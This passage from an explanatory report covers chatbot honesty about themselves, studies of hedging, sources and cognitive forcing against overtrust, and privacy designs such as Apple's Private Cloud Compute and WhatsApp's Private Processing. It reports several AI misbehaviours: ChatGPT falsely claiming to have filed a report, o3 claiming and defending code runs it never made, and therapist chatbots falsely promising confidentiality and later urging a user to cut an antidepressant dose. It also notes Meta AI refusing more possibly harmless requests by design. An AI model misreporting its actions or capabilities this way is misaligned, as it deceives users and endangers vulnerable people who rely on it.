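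The law covers how a system works as well as how it is advertised. Otherwise, a company could let its chatbot claim to be a doctor as long as its advertisements did not. The law should also make it harder for a platform to blame the user who wrote "licensed therapist" in a character's profile, since the platform deploys the system. A platform might still argue that its warnings prevent any implication that the character has a licence, but that argument would be weak if the character claimed to have one.

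Illinois goes further with HB 1806, which, according to Iftikhar and colleagues, forbids AI to make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate with patients as a therapist would. A therapy chatbot could break the law there without claiming any credentials. The stricter rule protects people from bad therapy as well as false labels, but it may take away help from those who cannot afford a human therapist. Brown University reports that Iftikhar and her colleagues think AI could reduce barriers of cost and availability if companies introduce it carefully.

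Neither law targets the promise of confidentiality that all five characters made. If a chatbot falsely makes that promise without mentioning a licence, a regulator would have to rely on general laws against deceiving consumers. Hengesbach and Winters want regulators to enforce those laws, and lawmakers to ban false claims about privacy as well as credentials.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

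OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how their models should describe themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec requires a model to be open about its knowledge, confidence, abilities and actions, particularly where the facts might surprise a reasonable user. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to create false impressions of itself and to be honest about what it did and did not do. Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, even when a business has restricted it to certain tasks, so that they can look elsewhere.

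Role-play complicates honesty rules. The honesty standards in Claude's constitution apply to sincere statements, so Claude may play a character in a story the user has set up, but it must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A similar distinction would help with therapist characters. A user can enjoy a fictional therapist and still sincerely want to know who will read the chat, and the chatbot should answer that question truthfully.

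The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they do not yet fully follow it. By February 2025 the Model Spec already included a rule against misleading users, but three months later ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had filed a report.

An honest model that never says what it believes to be false could still misdescribe a privacy policy it has never seen, so it also has to recognise when it lacks information. ChatGPT could have told Brooks that it had no way to file a report and could not see whether OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversation. Claude correctly stated one of its limits in the Heppner case when it replied that it was not a lawyer.

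### Testing what models claim about themselves

Tests from 2025 suggest that models' accounts of their own actions were often wrong but improving. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it frequently claimed to have run some, in one case on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. It often defended these claims when users questioned them. Transluce suggested that this might be partly because OpenAI's system removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, leaving it no record to consult when a user asked how it had reached an answer.

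OpenAI reported better results for GPT-5 than for o3 that August. When its researchers removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. On conversations typical of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI judged 4.8% of o3's responses deceptive, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering. Even at the lower rate, a service with hundreds of millions of users would produce many deceptive responses.

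Both tests covered what a model had done or received during a conversation. Published tests of what models claim about memory and privacy are much rarer, and the question put to the five Character.AI characters is one of the few direct examples. A larger test would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask each chatbot whether it remembers earlier chats, whether staff may read them and whether it can contact anyone, then compare the answers with the app's settings and policies. They should ask at the start of a conversation and again after a hundred messages, because the answers may change.

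### Is a standing disclaimer enough?

Companies mostly address the problem with a permanent notice, such as Character.AI's instruction to treat everything as fiction or ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes. The case for such notices is reasonable, since they cost companies almost nothing, stay true whatever the chatbot writes, and let people enjoy a fictional character without constant interruptions. Many people who talk to a therapist character doubtless know it isn't a therapist. A clear notice might also have helped Air Canada, since Rivers found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was less accurate than another.

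Hengesbach and Winters say it is an open question whether Character.AI's notices are enough when profiles and replies contradict them. An obvious weakness is that the notices are general and don't address the specific false promise. A user may ask "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" and get a direct no. The line about fiction at the bottom of the screen does not mention privacy, so the user may not connect it to that answer.

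Long conversations make the problem worse. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. In the Character.AI test, one therapist chatbot first advised the researcher to come off an antidepressant only under a doctor's guidance. Twenty-nine messages later it proposed a schedule for reducing the dose, and later still it wrote, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The notice below the text box stayed the same as the conversation became far more dangerous. Because a single tester steered each conversation, the test shows that such a change can happen, but not how often.

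Brooks's case is stronger evidence against relying on a notice, because he did question ChatGPT's claims. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times. He once asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it said no. His mistake was to keep checking with the system he doubted. Asking another chatbot that had not taken part in the conversation finally worked. A notice telling users to check elsewhere might have helped him more than one that only mentioned mistakes. But Adler knew far more about ChatGPT than any notice could have told him, and he still had to ask OpenAI.

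Repeating a notice will not help much if the notice addresses the wrong belief. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human. Brooks knew that ChatGPT was a machine, which is why he asked it to contact the people who ran it, but he would not have learned from the reminder that ChatGPT could not contact them.

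A service could instead correct the particular claim when it comes up. If a user asks a therapist character about confidentiality, the app could display the relevant part of its privacy policy outside the character's reply. If a user asks ChatGPT to report something, the app could show a real reporting form. Software that looks for such messages would miss some and interrupt a few stories unnecessarily, but users would see the correction while deciding whether to rely on the promise.

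## Showing doubt, giving sources and slowing users down

A standing notice is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Researchers have tested other ways to reduce overtrust in chatbot answers, including hedged wording, links to sources and interfaces that make people think before they accept advice. As with the reliance ratios, the results for right and wrong answers have to be read separately, because a design can reduce overtrust just by making people reject more answers, whether right or wrong.

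### Putting doubt into words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedged answers on 404 US adults. Participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, and all of them could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an invented AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but".

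| Group | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |

First-person hedges raised the share of questions people got right from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that increase could be due to chance. People without the AI did better, at 74.2%, partly because the AI was often wrong. About 93% of them searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers, so the AI's answers seem to have replaced searches that would have helped people more.

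The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, a hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52%, but also of right ones from 95% to 83%. In the first-person group, the effects were smaller, from 56% to 48% for wrong answers and from about 92% to 89% for right ones.

The first-person group was also warier of answers without a hedge, accepting 56% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. "I'm not sure" may have made people doubt the whole system, while "It's not clear" mainly made them doubt the answer it came with. Participants' comments fit this reading, since 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. But the analysis that separated right from wrong answers was exploratory and covered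 only eight questions.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on a model's trivia answers 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Replacing "pretty sure" with "fairly sure" raised reliance from 52% to 68%. The hedges in the medical experiment had much weaker effects, perhaps because several lines of detail and a list of links followed each one.

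### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Sunnie Kim, who led the medical experiment, later tested the effect of adding supporting material to a chatbot's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 US adults each answered eight obscure factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented chatbot that was right half the time. Theta gave its answer alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

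| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, participants accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but participants who saw sources still accepted right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones.

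Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the chatbot is. On these figures, people would reach more correct final answers with sources alone if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time, and with sources plus an explanation if it were right more often. Most chatbots are now far more accurate than that on ordinary questions, so removing their explanations would probably leave users with fewer correct answers overall, even though it would stop them from accepting some wrong ones.

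Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened at least one source got the question right 37% of the time and accepted the wrong answer the other 63%. Those who had sources but did not click were right 24% of the time. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Sources can also make users too confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. One participant in Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. Theta's sources were all real and mostly accurate, but a chatbot that cited irrelevant or invented pages might seem just as credible while giving users no way to catch its mistakes.

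Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other wrong explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them. This seems worth trying, since most people missed or ignored a mistake they could have caught with simple arithmetic.

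In five studies cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), with 731 participants in all, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A line drawn through a maze meets that condition because anyone can see whether it hits a wall, but a paragraph about Brazil usually doesn't because the reader has to look up the figures elsewhere.

### Making people think before they accept

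Cognitive forcing tries to make people pay that kind of attention. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three meals out of four. The researchers tried three forcing designs:

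- **On demand:** the person had to click to see the AI's suggestion.
- **Update:** the person decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

When the AI was wrong, people using these designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately and 49% for people without any AI. The designs also reduced how often people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient, from 64% to 48%.

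Across all the meals, though, forcing made almost no difference: people were correct 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, this implies that forcing lowered people's success on those meals from about 72% to 67%. The calculation is rough, and the drop could be chance, but it suggests that forcing led people to reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones.

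*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes a trade-off in which the most effective forcing designs often seemed frustrating or cumbersome. The cost was milder in the average ratings from Buçinca and colleagues. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use it were not significantly lower. More worryingly, the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings could easily choose one that hid the AI's mistakes.

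Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested giving people only part of an explanation while they looked for shortest routes or corrected short texts. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than with no explanation, but a full explanation worked better. The full solution to tasks like these is probably easy to check, so hiding part of it only makes checking harder.

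Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a similar idea with a language model. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans to count by eye. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, the advice implied the answer without stating it, so people had to work it out. That group became better at keeping their own answers when the advice was wrong, but they took much longer.

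All of the participants answered before they saw the advice, which is already a form of forcing. Someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day would probably not tolerate that for long. A product could reserve forcing for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as the dose of a medicine.

### CRiDiT: adjusting during the conversation

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to detect when a particular user trusts it too much or too little. It keeps two running scores from 0 to 1, one for the system's reliability and one for the user's trust, and responds when they diverge.

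To calculate the reliability score, the program divided a total weight of 1 between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "unknown", then added half of the unknown share to the trustworthy share. The initial shares were 0.85, 0 and 0.15, so the starting score was 0.85 + 0.075 = 0.925. During the session, a hidden researcher recorded good and bad events, including deliberate flaws in the chatbot's answers, and rated their severity. The program combined this evidence using a rule meant to stop many good events from hiding one serious fault.

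The trust score began with a questionnaire. Users accepted or rejected each AI answer and rated qualities such as its reliability. Their decisions to accept or reject accounted for about 85% of the weight in the new score, and their ratings accounted for the rest.

The program then subtracted the reliability score from the trust score and compared the gap with a threshold, which was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring:

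| Gap | Diagnosis | Message to the user | Planned instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Overtrust | Check the output carefully | Explain its uncertainty and limits |
| Within the threshold | Well calibrated | None | None |
| Below minus the threshold | Undertrust | The system generally performs well | Correct a flaw, or explain more if asked |

In practice, the hidden researcher chose when to send instructions to the model and which ones to send.

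Fifteen people took part, five for each kind of task, and their sessions produced 144 logged steps. The starting score of 0.925 came from the underlying model's result on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark that does not measure how well a model can weigh evidence in an employment dispute, for example. Participants' first trust scores were all lower, ranging from 0.540 to 0.746, so the program classed all 15 as undertrusting before the chatbot had answered anything. Yet their questionnaire answers averaged 5 out of 7, which suggested they were fairly willing to trust it. In a real product, this flaw could lead the program to urge people to rely on a chatbot before there was evidence that it could do the job.

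Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they scored the questions about privacy and risk the wrong way round, so a person who worried more about privacy started with a higher trust score. The thresholds were also too tight. The program would have flagged 103 of the 144 steps for action, and users would soon learn to ignore such frequent warnings.

When the program diagnosed overtrust, correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the chatbot's reliability score all six times, while explanations that added context narrowed it only once in four. This is partly because the researcher recorded a correction as good evidence, which raised the reliability score, but recorded no such evidence for added context. Users' trust rose after three of the six corrections. The gap narrowed because the reliability score moved closer to the user's trust, so the narrowing does not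 necessarily mean that users became more careful.

Correcting a wrong answer is useful, but a deployed chatbot would have to find its own mistakes. The hidden researcher knew where many of the flaws were because he or she had introduced them. Users could not be relied on to find them either. In 16 of the 25 cases where the researcher recorded a decline in the chatbot's performance, the user's trust score did not change.

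### CASELy: asking questions without giving advice

*Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes CASELy, a chatbot that helps students reflect on their emotions and their dealings with others. It is designed to give no advice so that it cannot give bad advice. A student describes how they would handle a difficult situation at university, and CASELy analyses the response. It then asks one question at a time, based on what the student wrote, without recommending or interpreting anything. It ends with a summary in the student's own words.

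The pilot study had four participants, all software engineering students. Three used the version with the dialogue and gave the experience an average score of 1.50 on a standard questionnaire. The fourth used a version without it and gave a score of 0. Hassan and colleagues conclude that limiting a chatbot's role can produce appropriate reliance, but they did not measure reliance, and one person is not enough for a comparison.

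The interviews support the more modest claim that at least some users noticed and valued the limits. One student appreciated that the chatbot had told her the decision was hers. Other remarks suggest the opposite. Hassan and colleagues support their claim that CASELy does not flatter with a student's remark that whether or not you think correctly, "he tells you that you think correctly", which sounds more like flattery. They also support their claim that users understood what the system was by quoting a student who felt she was talking to "someone real".

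CASELy does give some advice before the dialogue begins, when its analysis lists areas for improvement and a "suggested intervention" with practice exercises. Withholding advice makes sense when the user already has what they need to decide, for example when choosing how to approach a roommate about an argument. It would be of little use to a tenant who needs to know how much notice a landlord must give, because refusing to answer withholds right answers as well as wrong ones.

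### Do warnings lower trust in good answers too?

The evidence suggests that people ignore the blanket accuracy warnings most chatbots carry, whereas those who object to such warnings worry that they put users off good advice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they cite, by Kıyak and colleagues, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. Similarly, when CRiDiT's message appeared without any other action, users' trust scores stayed the same at 21 of 26 overtrust steps.

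The objection is stronger when people do notice a warning. Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and the implied answers. All three reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people less likely to use good advice. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the law school questions but not on the jar task. That improvement was measured on two questions, so it is too early to recommend disclaimers for reasoning tasks in general.

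The impersonal hedges in the medical experiment show how much a warning on every answer could cost. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions, gets 950 right, and hedges in one of two ways. If people reacted to each hedge as they did in the experiment, the results would be:

| Where the hedges appear | Right answers newly rejected | Wrong answers newly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 111 | 8 |
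| On 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones | 17 | 5 |

Hedging every answer would lose about 15 right answers for each extra wrong one that people rejected, while selective hedging loses between three and four. The larger loss might be worthwhile if a mistake could kill someone, but not for help with homework. People would probably stop noticing a hedge that appeared every time, which would reduce both its harm and its benefit.

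Selective hedging depends on some indication of which answers are doubtful, which is why matching a chatbot's wording to the model's internal confidence looked promising in the work of Steyvers and colleagues. A warning can also be specific without any measure of confidence. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three tasks. A tenant would learn more from a notice that a chatbot often confuses different states' rules than from one saying that it can make mistakes.

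### Do companies gain from chatbots that sound sure?

Even if hedging helps users, a company may avoid it for fear of losing them. The medical experiment gives that fear some support. People who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. But those who saw impersonal hedges rated it at 3.36, so a company might be able to express doubt without driving people away. Sources could even be good for business, since Theta's answers got their highest ratings for justification and usefulness when they came with both sources and an explanation.

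These ratings came from a single session, and none of the experiments measured whether people kept using or paying for a chatbot. A company might gain from honesty over time if users found out which answers were wrong. But people can like a tool that misleads them. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people choosing a car enjoyed an AI search tool more than an ordinary search engine, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

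A study in rural India suggests that warmth may sell better than certainty. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers mock-ups of WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same advice in different voices. One told stories about fellow health workers, while another cited the state health department in formal language. The workers then decided whether to follow advice that was sometimes wrong. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

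| Voice | Comparisons won when workers chose a favourite | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow health worker | 53 of 61 | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
| Health department | 11 of 61 | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The official voice sounded at least as sure as the friendly one, yet workers caught nearly all of its mistakes. They said its formal tone made them stop and compare the advice with their training. The friendly voice felt to them like a colleague confirming what they already did. A company that picked the more popular voice would choose the friendly one, and its users would follow almost every mistake.

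The result may not apply to people without medical training, who would have nothing to compare the advice with and might obey an official voice. It would also be dishonest for a chatbot to claim a health department's authority without having it. Still, of all the measures tested here, the official voice comes closest to reducing reliance on wrong answers without reducing reliance on right ones, although the workers liked it least.

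Wadhwa and colleagues worked with real health workers near their workplaces, but the advice was invented and no patient's care depended on it. Direct studies of how consumers detect and act on errors in real settings are rare, according to a June 2026 review by Blanchard and colleagues. AI companies are well placed to run such studies on chatbots in everyday use. They could randomly give some users hedged answers or more prominent sources, then record who checks an answer and who comes back the following month. To learn whether users were better off, they would also have to find out which answers were right, because clicks and subscriptions don't measure accuracy.

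## Making privacy protections real and visible

Better wording and links to sources don't change who can read a chat. Some users believe their chats are confidential when nothing keeps them so. A company can either correct that belief or change the service to make it true. Changing the service is harder, but it also protects people who never read a notice.

### How a phone can check a server before sending anything

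The surest way to keep a chat from a company is not to send it. A small language model can run on a recent phone, and the requests it answers never reach a server. The user then has to trust only the phone, its software and anyone who can unlock it. But a phone cannot run the largest models, so harder requests have to be sent elsewhere.

End-to-end encryption does not solve this. A messaging company can carry messages it cannot read because it only has to deliver them, whereas a model has to read a request to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes a way round the problem for requests that an iPhone, iPad or Mac cannot handle itself:

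1. The device prepares the request, leaves identifying details out of the routing information, and attaches a single-use credential that shows the request is valid without showing whose it is.
2. Apple's system suggests a few servers without knowing who is asking.
3. Each server sends a fingerprint of the software it is running, signed with a key that its security chip will not release. This proof is called attestation.
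4. The device looks for the fingerprint in a public log, from which Apple cannot remove an entry unnoticed. If it finds no match, it sends nothing.
5. The device encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can open it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address.
6. A server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it. Apple's staff have no tool for logging in to the server and looking around.

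Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. If Apple added a line of code that copied users' requests, it would have to list the altered version in the log, or devices would not use it. Apple promises to publish the listed software so that researchers can inspect it, but allows itself up to 90 days to do so. A bad version could run for weeks before an outsider could examine it, although Apple would know it was leaving evidence.

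WhatsApp's Private Processing works in much the same way. It handles tasks such as summarising unread messages and, since May 2026, has also run Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to the Meta AI chatbot. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the system runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. These create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the rest of the machine and the staff who run it should not be able to see into. An outside company, Cloudflare, keeps the log of approved software.

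### What attestation leaves to trust

Attestation shows which software a server runs, but someone still has to establish that the software is safe. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets the standard that any attempt to weaken the protection must either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. Outsiders disagree about how close Meta has come to meeting it. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a largely favourable commentary, Barczentewicz calls the system's transparency "still partial", and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon has questioned the public log.

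Users also depend on the chip makers. Meta's white paper treats attacks involving a colluding hardware vendor as out of scope. It also acknowledges that the memory on Meta's NVIDIA chips is not encrypted. Meta relies partly on the chips' packaging and speed to make spying on that memory difficult. Meta also makes the app that checks the server. Users can export a report of what the app sent and which servers handled it, but these reports are off by default.

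Web search is a more ordinary gap in these protections. When a question needs recent information, the model writes a search query that leaves the sealed area as readable text. The query goes first to Meta's other servers and then to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and it limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters each. But if a tenant asks about an eviction, a query could still include the name of a small town and an unusual dispute with a landlord. Users can see the exact queries and can turn web search off.

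In 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple still controls the software, keeps a public record of the hardware and, for the most sensitive components, requires proof from two independent vendors. But it wrote that the new servers would reach the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview. During that time, the name "Private Cloud Compute" covered servers with different levels of protection, and few users could have known the difference.

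### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several that would have let an attacker past the check on the server:

- **Files loaded after the fingerprint.** The server read some settings after the hardware had recorded its software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to load code that copied messages, and the fingerprint would have looked normal.
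- **Proof without a date.** An attacker who broke into one sealed server could have saved its proof and keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server that phones would accept. Each proof now includes a random number from the phone, so an old one no longer works.
- **Unverified updates.** The system believed the chip's own account of which security patches it had, so a chip with known weaknesses could have claimed to be up to date.

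Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. It chose not to fix the other eight, which the auditors rated as low severity or informational. A second firm, NCC Group (2025), assessed the message summaries and reported 21 findings. It noted that the guarantees depend on recent AMD and NVIDIA technology with "imperfect track records". It also noted that outsiders could verify the system fully only if Meta opened all the files and included them in the attestation.

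These results are a good reason to trust the system more than an unaudited one. They also show that a technical limit can fail without anyone breaking a promise, since Meta could have believed its staff couldn't read messages while a flaw allowed it. Both audits appeared before Incognito Chat, so they don't cover code Meta has added since.

### Encrypted storage in Proton's Lumo

Lumo, a chatbot that the Swiss company Proton launched in July 2025, uses encryption mainly to protect saved chats. Only the user's key can unlock them, so neither a thief who copies the stored chats nor a court that demands them would get readable text from Proton.

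Messages also travel to Lumo's servers encrypted, but the servers have to decrypt them to answer. In the design Proton described at launch, users had Proton's promise that it kept no logs, but their devices had no attested fingerprint to check. Lumo therefore protected old chats with a technical limit and the message being answered with Proton's promise. A user who heard only that Lumo was "encrypted" could easily assume that the technical limit covered both.

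### What private chats cost

Companies give up some features to protect chats in this way. Incognito Chat handled only text at first, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Its conversations also disappear by default, so a user may be unable to show a doctor the chatbot's advice a week later. Lumo ran on openly available models that Proton could host itself, so it could not use the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

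Private chats are also of little use for improving a model. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's original design, pointed out that Apple could keep its promise to retain nothing only if it did not train on the requests. Human review, like that done by OpenAI's contractors, would also be impossible. If many users switched to private chats, a company would have to find other ways to detect when its chatbot flatters people or makes things up.

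The risk to safety is harder to judge. A filter can run inside the sealed area and make the chatbot refuse a dangerous request. But Meta designed the system so that the company cannot find out the filter's result, even from the amount of data passing between the models, so nobody there can notice a threat and call the police. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told the BBC that Meta AI would compensate by refusing more requests that might be harmful. As a result, it will presumably refuse some harmless questions too.

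Alan Woodward, a security expert at Surrey University, thinks people's questions to an AI should stay private, but he warned the BBC of a lack of accountability. If a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, neither the family nor Meta could recover the conversation. The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting would have had a much weaker case without the attacker's chat logs.

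Barczentewicz acknowledges that the design makes both human safety review and personalised advertising harder, and thinks Meta made the right choice on each. This is easier to accept for advertising, where Meta bears most of the loss. Weaker safety review puts users and people they might hurt at risk, but that risk has to be weighed against the help people get by asking questions they would otherwise keep to themselves.

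### Warnings and redaction tools

Most chatbots have no such protection, and users need to know this before they type something private. Teaching people about privacy risks in general may not be enough. In the experiment by Ive and colleagues, 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of these risks, but even those who knew more were not consistently careful, perhaps because the researchers had promised everyone anonymity.

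A privacy warning seems to work best immediately before the disclosure. In *Sleights of Privacy*, Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2013) told students who would see their answers, then asked them personal questions. Students disclosed less when the notice described a wider audience, but a delay of only 15 seconds between the notice and the questions largely removed the effect. Chatbot users may see the terms of service months before they first mention an illness.

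Wang, Leon and colleagues (2014) tested better-timed reminders in *A Field Trial of Privacy Nudges for Facebook*. For six weeks, 28 people saw either pictures of some of the people who could read the post they were writing, or a ten-second countdown before it appeared. The pictures helped some people avoid unintended disclosures without much burden, while people found the countdown both useful and annoying. When a user types a diagnosis, a chatbot could similarly warn them that staff may read the chat. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook users were choosing what to show people they knew, whereas chatbot users usually have to disclose something to get a useful answer.

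Redaction tools help people disclose less while still getting an answer. Rescriber is a browser extension that offers to replace personal details in a ChatGPT prompt with a placeholder or a vaguer description. It did poorly in Wang, Taft and colleagues' test of rewritten comments, but in a 12-person study by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), it helped participants cut unnecessary disclosures. Their sense of protection depended on whether the tool caught details consistently. Rescriber can also run on a small model on the user's own computer, so redacting a prompt does not require sending the original text to another company.

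A group of 12 is too small to show how much less people would disclose in everyday use. The tool might backfire if users assumed a prompt without names was anonymous.

### Short privacy labels

A label can make information easier to find than it is in a long privacy policy. Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010), in *Standardizing Privacy Notices*, gave 764 people privacy policies in one of five formats, including tables modelled on nutrition labels. People who used the standardised tables answered questions about the policies faster and more accurately than those who had the full text. This is good evidence that labels improve understanding, but the study did not measure whether people then disclosed less.

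Privacy labels have worked less well in practice. Apple has required them in its App Store since late 2020. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* and found that people often misunderstood the terms or had never noticed the labels. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and in 2021 the *Washington Post* found that many were false. False labels are worse than no labels because they give careful users a reason to trust the app.

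A chatbot's label would need to include details that an app's label omits, such as whether staff can read a chat, whether deleting a chat erases it, and whether a technical limit or only a promise backs each claim. "Encrypted" would be a poor entry because it describes both Lumo's saved chats and the messages that its servers decrypt.

### A university's chatbot compared with ChatGPT

Many users judge privacy by more obvious signs than a label, such as whose name is on the screen. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) studied a German university that had put its own logo, colours and interface on commercial and open models. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Microsoft ran in a Swedish data centre. ChatGPT used the same model at the time.

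The researchers surveyed 526 students and employees between March and May 2025. The main comparison covers the 116 who used both chatbots at least once a month, most of them research or administrative staff. They answered the same questions about each, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
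| Made-up facts noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Care taken over possible errors | 4.18 | 4.13 |

The differences in privacy concerns, trust and made-up facts were statistically significant, and the one in privacy concerns was by far the largest.

People had some good reasons to worry less about the university's chatbot than about ChatGPT. The university excluded chats from training, collected little data and had the chats processed within the EU. Nearly nine in ten of these participants used the free version of ChatGPT, where OpenAI trains on chats unless the user opts out. Still, anyone who thought their chats with the university's chatbot stayed on campus was wrong.

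Whether people reached these beliefs by learning about the safeguards is less clear. Hannig and colleagues gave participants five true-or-false statements about the university's chatbot, such as that the university had trained its models (it had not). About 15% got none right and 22% got all five. The gap in privacy concerns was about 1.2 points in both groups. If people had based their beliefs on the safeguards, the gap should probably have differed between those who knew more about the system and those who knew nothing.

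This is suggestive, but the test wasn't specifically about privacy, and the study could have missed a half-point difference between the best and worst informed. The university's reputation may have played a part, since people who trusted the university more had slightly fewer privacy concerns about its chatbot (a correlation of −0.19). Their trust in the university was unrelated to their concerns about ChatGPT.

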